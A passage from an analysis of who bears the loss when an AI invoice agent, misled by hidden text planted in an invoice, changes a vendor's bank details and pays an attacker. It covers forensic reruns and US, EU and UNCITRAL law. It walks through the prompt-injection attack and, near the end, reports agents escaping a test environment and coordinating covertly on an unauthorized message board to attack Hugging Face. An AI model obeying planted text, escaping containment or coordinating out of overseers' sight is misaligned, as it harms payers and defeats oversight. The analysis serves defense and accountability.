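A model may also write nothing about its decision to replace one account number with another, because the step is simple enough to take without explanation.

Written reasoning is still a good source of leads because investigators can test its claims. If the model wrote that the vendor had confirmed the change, they can look for the confirmation. If the model quoted a sentence from the invoice, they can delete that sentence and run the agent again. If the model never mentioned the invoice, they have learned almost nothing about whether the invoice affected the action.

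### The three possible causes of E7

The table shows what investigators could expect if the cause was the hidden text, a forged account number in plain sight, or the agent's own mistake. The last case again assumes that the agent copied the number from a small bill in the same batch.

| Evidence | Planted instruction | False fact | Agent's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels | ACCT-9921 came from the $88,000 invoice | ACCT-9921 came from the $88,000 invoice | ACCT-9921 came from the small bill |
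| Counterfactual reruns | Deleting the hidden text stops most payments to the attacker | Correcting the visible number stops most of them | The mistake is probably rare, and editing the $88,000 invoice makes little difference |
| Passage scores | High for the hidden text | High for the line with the forged number | High for the small bill |
| Written reasoning | May mention the instruction, or give some other reason | Probably mentions new bank details | May cite the $88,000 invoice, which does not contain the number |

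Labels can separate the agent's error from the two kinds of manipulation only if they identify individual documents. If every outside document were just labeled "untrusted", the first row would be the same in all three columns. Reruns are the best way to distinguish a planted instruction from a false fact, because investigators can change one and leave the other in place.

A careful attacker might put both hidden text and a false visible account number in an invoice. Investigators would then need to test four versions: the original, one without the hidden text, one with the correct visible account number, and one with both corrections. In an invented example, the agent pays the attacker in 15 of 20 runs with the original, 13 without the hidden text, 12 with the correct account number, and 1 with both corrections. Either manipulation alone is enough to mislead the agent in most runs, so removing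 only one makes little difference. An investigator who tested only the hidden text might wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

The agent's own error is the hardest to demonstrate. If it happens in 5% of runs, investigators need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Removing the small bill would prevent the error, since the agent would have nowhere else to get the number. In that sense the bill was a cause of the payment, although it contained nothing false and no instruction. If the $88,000 invoice also contained hidden text, and the error is equally common with and without that text, investigators have evidence of an attempted attack but no evidence that the attack contributed to the loss.

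If the company kept no labels and the supplier has retired the model, scores from a stand-in model and any surviving reasoning may favor one explanation but cannot establish it. Investigators could still report that ACCT-9921 appeared only in the hidden text, if the saved inputs show this, and that nobody at the company had asked for the change. The "unknown" row of their findings would still include whether the agent followed the instruction or merely picked up the number.

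## When the deploying company is responsible

Courts will generally start by treating the change of account at E4 and the payment at E7 as the company's own acts, whether the agent obeyed the hidden text or merely copied the account number from it. A court can therefore often assign responsibility without knowing which of the two happened. Who bears the loss also depends on what the company owes the vendor, what it agreed with its bank and how careful each party was.

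### The agent as an instrument

A *legal person* can own property, make contracts and be sued. Companies are legal persons, but AI agents are not, and a judgment against the invoice agent would be worthless because it has no money. An AI agent is also not an agent in the legal sense of a person who acts for someone else. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, excludes computer programs from that role and treats them as instruments of the people who use them.

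When a human clerk exceeds their authority, the company can sometimes argue that the clerk's act does not bind it. That argument is a poor fit for software treated as a tool, so a company whose software went wrong usually has to rely on another argument, such as fraud or mistake.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, applies the same idea to contracts. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which the official comments say includes acts of the person's software. Section 14, which the Maine Legislature enacted as *§9414. Automated transaction*, allows two programs to form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did. According to the comments, the intention needed to form a contract comes from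 programming and using the machine.

The Act has no rule for software that an outsider has deceived. The comments to section 9 allow a company to prove fraud or forgery. Section 10 deals with errors in transmission and leaves most errors by software to the ordinary law of mistake. It also has a rule that could matter to a vendor whose invoice an attacker altered on its way to the company. If the two had agreed to confirm bank details by phone, and the vendor kept to the agreement but the company skipped a call that would have exposed the change, the vendor could avoid the effect of the altered invoice.

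The Act also excludes bank transfers, which have their own statute. It can help decide whether the company's agent validly ordered $88,000 of goods, but not whether the bank must return the money from E7.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation that the UN's trade-law commission adopted in July 2024, addresses unexpected behavior more directly. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system to carry it out, unless the parties to the contract have agreed on another procedure for attributing it (UNCITRAL, 2025). A company can't disown the action just because the result was unexpected.

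Under Article 8, an optional exception, the other party may not rely on an action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. Suppose planted text makes the agent order 1,000 extra units from an innocent vendor. The company would probably be bound, unless the order was so odd that the vendor should have asked about it. If the vendor planted the text, the company can easily prove that the vendor knew the order was unexpected. But as prompt injection becomes better known, the company will find it harder to prove that it could not reasonably have expected such an order.

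Neither article mentions deception by an outsider, and Article 7 leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other law. The Model Law also has no force until a country enacts it.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its AI. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterward. Air Canada's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow that. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

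Nobody had tampered with Air Canada's chatbot, and the airline controlled everything on its website. The decision therefore gives only indirect support for holding a company responsible when its agent acts on a manipulated invoice from an outsider, and it does not bind other courts.

### California's ban on the autonomy defense

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies when a plaintiff claims that AI caused harm. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

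The bill removes one defense but creates no new grounds for a lawsuit. Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. Suppose the hidden text had also made the agent send a contractor's tax records to the attacker, and the contractor sued. The company could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own, but it could still argue that the leak did not cause the contractor's losses, that it could not have foreseen such an attack, or that the agent supplier was partly to blame.

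The bill does not mention deceived agents. A company can probably still argue, on grounds of causation or foreseeability, that an attacker manipulated its agent, since this is different from arguing that the agent acted autonomously. But the argument may not help much, because an outsider's crime does not usually excuse a defendant who should have guarded against that crime.

### Does the company still owe the vendor?

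If the $88,000 invoice was entirely fake, the company has lost the money but owes the real vendor nothing. If the vendor delivered the goods and an attacker added hidden text to its genuine bill, the company normally still owes the debt, because sending the money to a stranger does not fulfill its promise to pay the vendor. It would have to pay again, for a total of $176,000 on an $88,000 delivery.

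But the vendor may have contributed to the fraud. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), one car dealer agreed to buy 20 Ford Explorers from another for about $736,000. A hacker got into the email account of the seller's sales manager and sent the buyer false wiring instructions. The buyer paid the hacker and collected the cars, and the seller sued for the price.

The trial court ruled for the seller without a trial. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed because nobody had determined whether each dealer had taken reasonable care. It drew on contract law, agency law and a rule for checks obtained by impostors, and concluded that the loss should fall on the party better placed to prevent it. If both had been careless, the trial court was to divide the loss according to their fault.

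In a hypothetical case where a court finds the company 70% at fault and the vendor 30%, the vendor could collect $61,600 of its $88,000.

The Sixth Circuit case involved people reading emails, and the opinion is unpublished and not binding precedent. The court's approach still fits the invoice case well because it depends on who could have stopped the fraud, regardless of whether a clerk or a program read the message. It does little to help the company in the basic version of the invoice case, where the vendor was not careless and the company let its agent change bank details without asking anyone.

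### Must the bank refund the payment?

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted with small variations, governs most bank transfers between businesses. A payment order is authorized if the customer approved it or is bound by it under agency law. The controller approved a payment to this account, and the company's own software submitted it, so the order at E7 was very probably authorized. A person who is tricked into sending money has still told the bank to send it, so the bank owes no refund.

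Even an unauthorized order can bind the company under Article 4A, if three conditions are met:

1. The company and the bank had agreed on a security procedure, such as a login and a one-time code.
2. The procedure was a commercially reasonable protection against unauthorized orders.
3. The bank accepted the order in good faith and followed the procedure, along with any written restrictions from the company.

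The company can then avoid the loss only by proving that the order did not come, even indirectly, from someone it had entrusted with payments or someone who had gained access through its own systems. This would be hard in the invoice case, because the attack went through the company's own agent.

The receiving bank had no duty to check whether the name on the payment matched the name on the account. A claim against it is more tempting because the payment named the vendor but went to an account in another name. Under section 4A-207, however, a receiving bank may rely on the account number alone unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people.

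*Studco v. 1st Advantage* (2025) shows how far this protection goes. Criminals posing as a steel supplier emailed new bank details to Studco, a building-products company. Studco then made four payments, totaling about $559,000, to someone else's account at the credit union 1st Advantage. The credit union's software had generated warnings about the mismatched names, but nobody read them. A trial court ordered 1st Advantage to pay. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit reversed the judgment because section 4A-207 requires actual knowledge, so it was not enough that the credit union would have known if its staff had looked.

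The company can also argue that it does not have to cover a misdirected payment of this kind unless its own bank can prove it warned the company beforehand that transfers may be processed by number alone. Banks normally include that warning in their account agreements, so the company should check its agreement for it.

Other countries protect payers differently. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account number before a euro transfer and warn the payer if it doesn't. At E7, a person at the company would see such a warning only if the agent passed it on.

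### Changing one fact at a time

If the agent had submitted the payment without approval, skipping E5 and E6, the vendor's claim would be the same. The company could tell its bank that no employee had authorized the payment, but the bank would reply that the company had given its software the power to pay. An internal company rule would not help, because the bank could not have known about it. But if the company had instructed the bank in writing to accept payments above $50,000 only with a named person's confirmation, and the bank accepted the order without it, the bank would fail the third condition and might have to refund the $88,000.

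Liability for an *ignored warning* depends on who ignored it. If the approval screen displayed "bank details changed today" and the controller approved the payment anyway, a court would be more likely to put the loss on the company. A federal court in Florida reasoned this way in *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), where hackers had diverted a payment of about $570,000 for trucks. The buyer bore the loss because it had received new instructions with a different bank, location and account holder and had not called to check. If the receiving bank's software generated the warning and nobody there read it, *Studco* protects the bank. If a bank employee read it before the bank credited the attacker's account, the bank could be liable.

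An unread warning can count against the company but not against the bank, because the company's care depends on what it should have known, while the bank's liability depends on what it actually knew.

In a third version, the attacker uses a *compromised vendor mailbox* to send a genuine bill from the vendor's real address, with hidden text added. This is close to *Beau Townsend*. If the vendor had ignored signs of a break-in or used a weak password without a second login step, it might have to bear part of the loss, but the company would still have to explain why nobody called the vendor before E4. If the attacker had instead broken into the company's mailbox and altered the bill there, the vendor's security would be irrelevant. The bank's duties do not depend on how the attacker got the false details into the invoice.

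### Reasonable care when injection is a known risk

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Many US courts do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties who have a contract, so the vendor would normally sue for the price instead. The company's carelessness still matters when a court divides a loss, as in *Beau Townsend*, or when the company tries to recover money from a supplier. Outsiders, such as people whose data the agent sent to an attacker, can also sue the company for negligence.

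By December 2026, a company could hardly claim that prompt injection was unforeseeable, because the EchoLeak findings had been public for more than a year and the invoice campaign of October 2026 had targeted financial controllers.

Foreseeing a danger does not oblige a company to take every possible precaution. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a drifting barge. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

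```
B < P x L
```

For a precaution that reduces the risk without removing it, *P* is the reduction in probability. To use invented figures throughout, suppose the company makes 200 changes of bank details a year, and confirming each one by phone costs $15 of staff time, or $3,000 a year. The calls reduce the yearly chance of an $88,000 loss from 6% to 1%. The expected saving is 0.05 × $88,000 = $4,400, more than the calls cost, so a company that omitted them would be negligent under this test. Having an employee reread all 20,000 invoices at $3 each would cost $60,000. Even if that removed the whole 6% risk, it would save only $5,280, so the company could reasonably decide against it.

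Courts rarely have such exact numbers, but they weigh the same factors. The comparison favors cheap controls at the few points where an agent can do serious damage. In the invoice case, these controls are a call to the vendor on a known number, a separate approval for E4, and a screen that highlights a new account. A company that relied only on an injection filter would have a much weaker defense.

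A deploying company could be held responsible even if other companies were equally lax. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm, and their owner had not fitted working radios that could have received weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still found the tugs unseaworthy, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Industry rules can also raise expectations. Since June 2026, Nacha, which sets the rules for the main US network for electronic payments between bank accounts, has required all businesses that send payments through the network to have risk-based procedures for detecting fraud.

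Reasonable care does not guarantee that an attack will fail. Suppose an employee had called the vendor's usual number before E4, but the attacker had taken over that phone line and confirmed the change. The company might have done everything a court could expect, but it could still owe the vendor the price, because a contractual debt does not depend on whether the company was careless.

### Logs as evidence for and against the company

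In a dispute like *Beau Townsend*, each side has to show how careful it was. The audit trail could prove that an employee called the vendor, or that the bill came from the vendor's own mailbox with the hidden text already in it. If the company sues the agent supplier, a saved copy of the screen from E5 would show what the product left out.

The same record can prove the company's negligence. It might show that the gateway had flagged three similar invoices in November and that nobody had responded. If the company's own tests had shown that most controllers missed a changed account number, the results would help the controller but also prove that the company knew its approval screen did not work. Once it knew this, the company would have to fix the screen, or at least be able to explain why it had not.

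If the company takes this as a reason to record less, as some lawyers will, it would mostly be losing its own account of events, because the bank's records and the vendor's emails would survive. Deleting records once a lawsuit is likely is worse, because a court can penalize the company for it. The company should also not hesitate to repair the agent after an incident, since in US federal courts a plaintiff generally can't use later safety improvements to prove negligence.

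### Chairman Ferguson's remarks on audit trails

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, the main US law against unfair and deceptive business practices. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected to describing AI agents as independent actors. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he did not think people would ask what to do about the tool if "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it."

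Ferguson also said that companies had described some systems as acting beyond human control, but that the audit trails later showed the systems doing what someone had told them to do. He suggested that the FTC's power over companies that fail to disclose data breaches might extend to AI developers. He wanted the agency to use the powers it has and did not call for new laws.

Zweifel-Keegan, who works for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, writes that Ferguson's position on audit trails "creates a de facto federal standard". In his view, companies will need logs that can't be altered, showing who authorized a task, which permissions they granted and what limits applied.

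Ferguson announced no such standard. Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) describes his remarks as an enforcement instinct with no rule, statute or court decision behind it. The FTC's other statements also make a logging rule unlikely. Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs Focus on Kids Privacy Sparing Rulemaking* (2026) quotes the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau as saying in January that there was "no appetite" for AI rules. Koenig's *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (2026) reports that Ferguson told lawmakers in April that the FTC should not become an overarching regulator of AI.

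The remarks do indicate what FTC investigators may ask for. Five days later, an agency spokesperson confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). A company that can produce a clear record will be in a better position if its agent harms consumers. The FTC may never take an interest in the invoice case, because the company lost its own money.

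Ferguson's comparison also leaves out the main difficulty with manipulated input, which is that two people gave this tool instructions. The controller asked it to process the day's invoices, and the attacker told it to replace an account number. An audit trail of E4 might show an agent carrying out an instruction, as Ferguson described, but the instruction would be the attacker's.

Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, gives a version of the argument that better accounts for this. He holds the deploying company responsible for the tasks it assigns, the systems and credentials it lets the agent use, and the people it chooses to approve and supervise the work. On this view, the company is responsible for E4 because it let software that reads strangers' documents change bank details, even though nobody at the company asked for this particular change.

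### The case against putting everything on deployers

Holding the deploying company responsible for its agent's actions is simple for outsiders. A vendor, for example, knows whom to bill without having to find out which firm trained the model or designed the approval screen. The company also decides what the agent may do, so liability gives it a reason to restrict the agent's permissions.

But the company can't fix the model, and often can't change the approval screen. If it bears every loss, its suppliers have less reason to make their products safer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent supplier has 1,000 customers and could build a better approval screen for $200,000. The new screen would prevent ten losses a year of $88,000 each, or $880,000 in total. The improvement is clearly worth making, but each customer expects to save only $880 a year, too little to justify hard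 negotiations with the supplier. A supplier that pays for none of the losses may decide to spend the $200,000 on something else.

Competition could solve this if customers could compare how well products resist prompt injection and switch to the safer one. But a buyer can't easily measure how often an agent will obey hidden text, and the supplier's next update may change that rate.

Ferguson's record adds to the concern. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented from an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that a provider is not liable merely because customers could misuse a product that also has lawful uses. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025, partly because the complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing itself, or that it knew or had reason to know that users would break the law with its tool (Holland & Knight, 2026).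 Under that approach, an agent supplier would probably not violate Section 5 just because an attacker had misused its product, but it could if it exaggerated the product's safety. On the same day as his Rytr dissent, Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay for making deceptive claims about what its AI could do.

The incentive problem is a good reason to look beyond attribution, but a weak reason to make the vendor seek its money from the supplier. A court can hold the company responsible to outsiders and still let it recover some of the loss from a supplier whose product was defective. AB 316 allows for this, since it also bars developers from using the AI's autonomy as a defense and permits evidence of other parties' fault. Whether the company can recover anything depends on its contracts and on product liability law. Placing the whole loss on suppliers would create the opposite problem,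 because companies would have less reason to limit what their agents can do.

### Who is responsible inside the company

A company is generally responsible to outsiders for mistakes its employees make at work, so an internal chart of responsibilities won't determine who pays the vendor, though it can determine who has to prevent the next attack. Brinsa distinguishes between the instructions and defaults developers build into a product, the access the deploying company grants, and the user's request. The company controls the access and the request, usually through different people.

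Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is voluntary and does not decide who is liable for a loss. One of its four parts is about keeping people meaningfully accountable for what agents do. It asks organizations to divide responsibility among senior decision-makers, the teams that build or configure agents, security staff and users. In the invoice case, the division could look like this:

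| Role | Responsible for | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Senior finance management | Deciding whether any agent may change bank details, and which actions need a person's approval | E4, E6 |
| Team that configures the agent | Setting its permissions, testing it, and checking what the approval screen displays | E3–E5, E7 |
| Security team | Testing the agent with planted instructions and responding to warnings | E2, E4 |
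| Controller | Giving the agent a proper task, and checking what the screen makes it possible to check | E1, E6 |

The framework also recommends human approval before high-impact actions and regular checks that this oversight works. A company shouldn't rely on the controller as its only safeguard, because it has to allow for both prompt fatigue and what the framework calls automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it has usually been right.

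The person in each role needs the authority to act. A security analyst who finds that the agent obeys hidden text must be able to suspend it, even on a day when invoices are due. Someone also has to be responsible for decisions that no single team clearly controls. At many companies, the finance department would assume that the technical team had approved the permission used at E4, and the technical team would assume that finance had asked for it. The company should record who granted that permission, when and for what purpose, and set a date for that person to review it.

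## When suppliers, insurers or the attacker bear the loss

Suppose the $88,000 invoice was genuine and the company has paid it twice, once to the attacker and once to the vendor. The company's bank owes it no refund, but the company can still try to recover the money from the firm that sold it the agent, from the attacker or from an insurer. The insurer is the most likely to pay, provided the company bought the right cover before the attack.

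### Supplier contracts

A company's contract with the agent supplier usually limits what the company can recover, even if the product was at fault. The table compares the 2025 versions of three sets of standard business terms. Suppliers revise these terms often, and large customers negotiate their own, so a company needs to check the version it accepted.

| | Anthropic, Commercial Terms of Service | OpenAI, Services Agreement | Microsoft Customer Agreement |
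|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's responsibility | Deciding whether outputs suit its purpose and when a person should review them | Checking outputs, with human review where appropriate | Controlling who uses the product, and any use that breaks the agreement |
| Warranty | None that outputs are accurate or free of errors | The service will largely match its documentation | Online services will meet their service-level agreement, which is mostly about availability |
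| General cap on liability | Fees from the previous 12 months | Fees from the previous 12 months | Fees for the product from the 12 months before the incident |
| Main indemnity | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims |

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal claims. These indemnities would help a customer sued by a publisher over copied text, but none covers the customer's own loss from a prompt injection.

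The supplier will also point out that it told the customer in its terms to review outputs, and that the controller approved this payment at E6. The company can answer that the supplier's screen left out the new bank account. If the documentation described a screen that displays every changed account, and the new account was missing from the screen saved at E5, a warranty like OpenAI's could let the company prove a breach without explaining why the model followed the instructions in the invoice. The company should keep a copy of the documentation from the day it bought the product, because the supplier can edit the online version.

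Even if the company proves that the supplier breached the contract, it may recover little. Suppose it pays the agent supplier $2,000 a month, and the contract caps liability at the previous 12 months' fees. The company can recover at most $24,000, or 27% of its loss, and must bear the other $64,000 itself. If it had bought the product only five months before E7, the maximum would be $10,000. Many caps apply to all claims together, so a second fraudulent payment would not raise the limit.

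The company may not get even that much. Business terms usually exclude "indirect" or "consequential" losses, and the supplier will argue that theft by an outsider falls within that exclusion. The company will reply that a payment to the wrong account is the most direct loss an invoice agent can cause. A court would consider whether the loss followed naturally from the breach, and could decide either way. Courts often refuse to enforce liability caps in cases of fraud or deliberate wrongdoing, and some also refuse in cases of gross negligence. A record that the company had reported the missing account number in November, and that the supplier had ignored the report, would therefore help the company more than another technical analysis of the model.

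If the company bought the agent from a separate supplier, it normally has no contract with the model developer. The supplier can try to recover its loss from the developer, but that claim is capped too. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, objects that frontier developers use business contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that can hardly test or fix the model. That is a fair description of the incentives here, though the group's model legislation addresses catastrophic harm and would not help with an $88,000 payment. Caps also exist for a practical reason, since a supplier that earns $24,000 a year from a customer can't guarantee every payment that customer makes without charging far more.

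### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer without proving carelessness. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 extends this to software, including AI systems, for products that suppliers place on the EU market from December 9, 2026. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products, so it would apply to an agent already on sale at the time of the invented fraud on December 5. A product that is substantially modified later can count as a new product.

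The directive does not help the company recover its $88,000, but it could help people the same attack harmed. Suppose the invoice's hidden text had also made the agent delete the controller's family photos on the same laptop. The controller could claim against the agent supplier, but would have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

A product is *defective* if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people will foreseeably use the product, whether it keeps learning, and whether it meets the cybersecurity requirements relevant to its safety. An invoice agent will foreseeably read documents from strangers, so a supplier could hardly call hidden text an unforeseeable use. The supplier also can't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker if a defect in its product contributed to the damage. If the supplier failed to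 release an update needed to keep the product safe, it can't escape liability by showing that the product was safe when first sold.

The controller would know very little about how the product works, and the directive addresses this in two ways. Once the controller has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of the injection filter. The order has to be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court must also presume certain facts unless the supplier disproves them:

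- It presumes a defect if the supplier withholds evidence it had to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- It presumes a causal link if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It can presume either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the link is likely.

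The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the supplier still has, so the controller should ask the supplier at once to preserve its logs.

The company cannot claim under the directive because only natural persons (human beings) can. The claim must also be for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage or loss of data, and the directive excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. Losing money without any such damage, known as *pure economic loss*, does not qualify. The controller could therefore sue over the photos, and no contract could cap that claim, but the company would have to rely on its capped contract or on national law for the $88,000. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases.

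### The US economic loss rule

US law reaches a similar result through the *economic loss rule*. Under some form of this rule, most states require a buyer who has lost only money because a product failed to sue under the contract, not for negligence or a defective product. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a leading case, faulty turbines damaged only themselves, but the ships' operators lost income and had to pay for repairs. The Supreme Court rejected their product liability claim because commercial buyers can protect themselves through warranties, price and insurance. It was a maritime case, but many state courts have followed its reasoning.

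That reasoning is less convincing when a small company has clicked "accept" on terms it could not change. But the company could still have bought insurance, and courts rarely waive the rule because a contract was one-sided. Some states allow a separate claim for misrepresentation. If a salesperson promised that the agent could never change bank details without approval, the company might sue over that promise, though many contracts state that the customer relied on nothing outside the written terms.

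US courts are also still deciding whether AI software counts as a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developer. The economic loss rule did not block that claim because it arose from a teenager's death. In the invoice case, the company could persuade a court that the agent was a defective product and still lose because its only injury was financial.

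The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill that Congress has not passed, would change this. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* says the bill's sections on developers and deployers cover "harm to business or consumer", and that its definition of harm includes financial injury. The company could sue over a defective design, a missing warning or a broken express promise. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a court could also infer a defect without proof of a specific one, if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and was not caused solely by something else. In the invoice case, the supplier would blame the attacker, and the company could reply that the attacker was not the sole cause because hidden text works only on an agent that obeys it.

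The bill would also make deployers liable for unauthorized changes or misuse. A deployer could ask a court to dismiss the case against it if the developer was solvent and available to be sued, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A separate part of the bill addresses unconscionable limits on liability. Mondaq reports that under a comparable rule in a 2026 draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, courts would not enforce contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. If a court found the $24,000 cap unreasonable under such a rule, the company could pursue the whole $88,000.

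### Existing law or new law?

The Trump administration has rejected new AI safety rules in favor of existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also argues that existing law would work better than new rules.

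A developer that has to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and courts can act before Congress passes a law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that the common law is flexible enough to apply established principles to new technology. But Ohm also urged Congress to adopt *strict liability* for AI developers, which would make them pay for harm even if they had been careful.

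Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that the administration's plan works only if existing law makes someone liable. An agent might do something that would be a crime for a human, he told Bloomberg, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Many crimes require intent, and negligence requires carelessness. If the developer and the customer both took reasonable care and neither intended the harm, a victim may have nobody to sue. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that courts have set few precedents on who pays for such damage or how careful AI companies have to be, and that these questions are harder to settle because both the developer and the user shape what a model does.

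The gap Weil describes is narrower in the invoice case because the attacker intended the theft and is liable for it. That helps the company little if nobody can find the attacker. Weil's objection is strongest against relying on liability alone, because the administration assumes in its argument that creators are already liable, which is unsettled.

Three proposals in Congress would assign more of the liability, though none is law. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around October 1, 2026, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Chinese-language news report, describes the bill's main provisions. Operators would face criminal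 and civil liability for hacking damage their agents cause if they deployed the agents knowingly and recklessly. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute both operators and developers.

This would probably not help with the $88,000, because the invoice agent used permissions the company had given it and so didn't break into anything. The bill is a much better fit for cases where an attacker turns an agent against another firm's computers.

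Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of her CLAIM Act on October 7. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that those harmed could seek damages. Stanciuc writes that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. That would close much of Weil's gap.

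The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline that includes civil penalties and leaves states free to adopt stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the discussion draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

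Who bears the loss depends largely on who counts as a third party. A contractor whose tax records the agent sent to the attacker would clearly count as one. The deploying company chose the product and agreed to the supplier's terms, so the supplier would argue that the company is a customer and must rely on the contract. Lawmakers could settle this by stating whether a business that uses an agent can sue over its own financial loss.

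Some policymakers would instead exempt developers from liability if they accepted outside audits and disclosed more about their systems, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025). Audits might prevent some losses like the one at E7, but a company that still suffered one would have no claim against the developer.

### The lawsuit over OpenAI's agents

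Courts may answer some of these questions before Congress does. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on September 30 that OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic considered liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

The best-known of these attacks hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had carried out the attack after escaping a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, later investigated. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files to coordinate the attack, and that about 700 of them carried it out.

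OpenAI had built the models and was running them itself, nobody outside the company had planted instructions for these agents, and Hugging Face had not agreed to any cap on its losses from such an attack. The case for making the developer pay is therefore about as strong as it can be. If a court still found OpenAI not liable, Weil's objection would look much stronger. A ruling against OpenAI would establish little about the invoice case, where the supplier could argue in its defense that the customer had set the agent's permissions, accepted a contract and received a malicious document from an outsider.

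### Pursuing the attacker

Only the attacker is almost certainly liable. The company can sue for fraud and for the return of its money, and prosecutors can charge wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money by deception using electronic communications. An email with a doctored invoice fits that description whether it was meant to deceive a person or a program.

However, the company can collect only if it finds the attacker or the money. The account that received the $88,000 may belong to a *money mule*, someone who lends an account to criminals, and the money may have left it within hours. The audit trail can prove where the payment went, but it doesn't contain the attacker's name. A court can order the receiving bank to identify the account holder, who may be abroad, penniless or using a stolen identity.

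Reporting a fraud quickly makes a large difference to how much money can be recovered. According to the 2024 report of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, its recovery team tried to stop transfers in about 3,000 cases that year and froze about 66% of the money involved. A typical victim's chances are lower, because the team takes on cases where it can still act. In the same year, the center received more than 21,000 complaints about business email compromise alone, with losses of about $2.8 billion. The FBI's procedure for international transfers generally requires a report within 72 hours. In the invented case, the company learned of the fraud from the vendor's reminder 23 days after E7, when there was probably little left to freeze.

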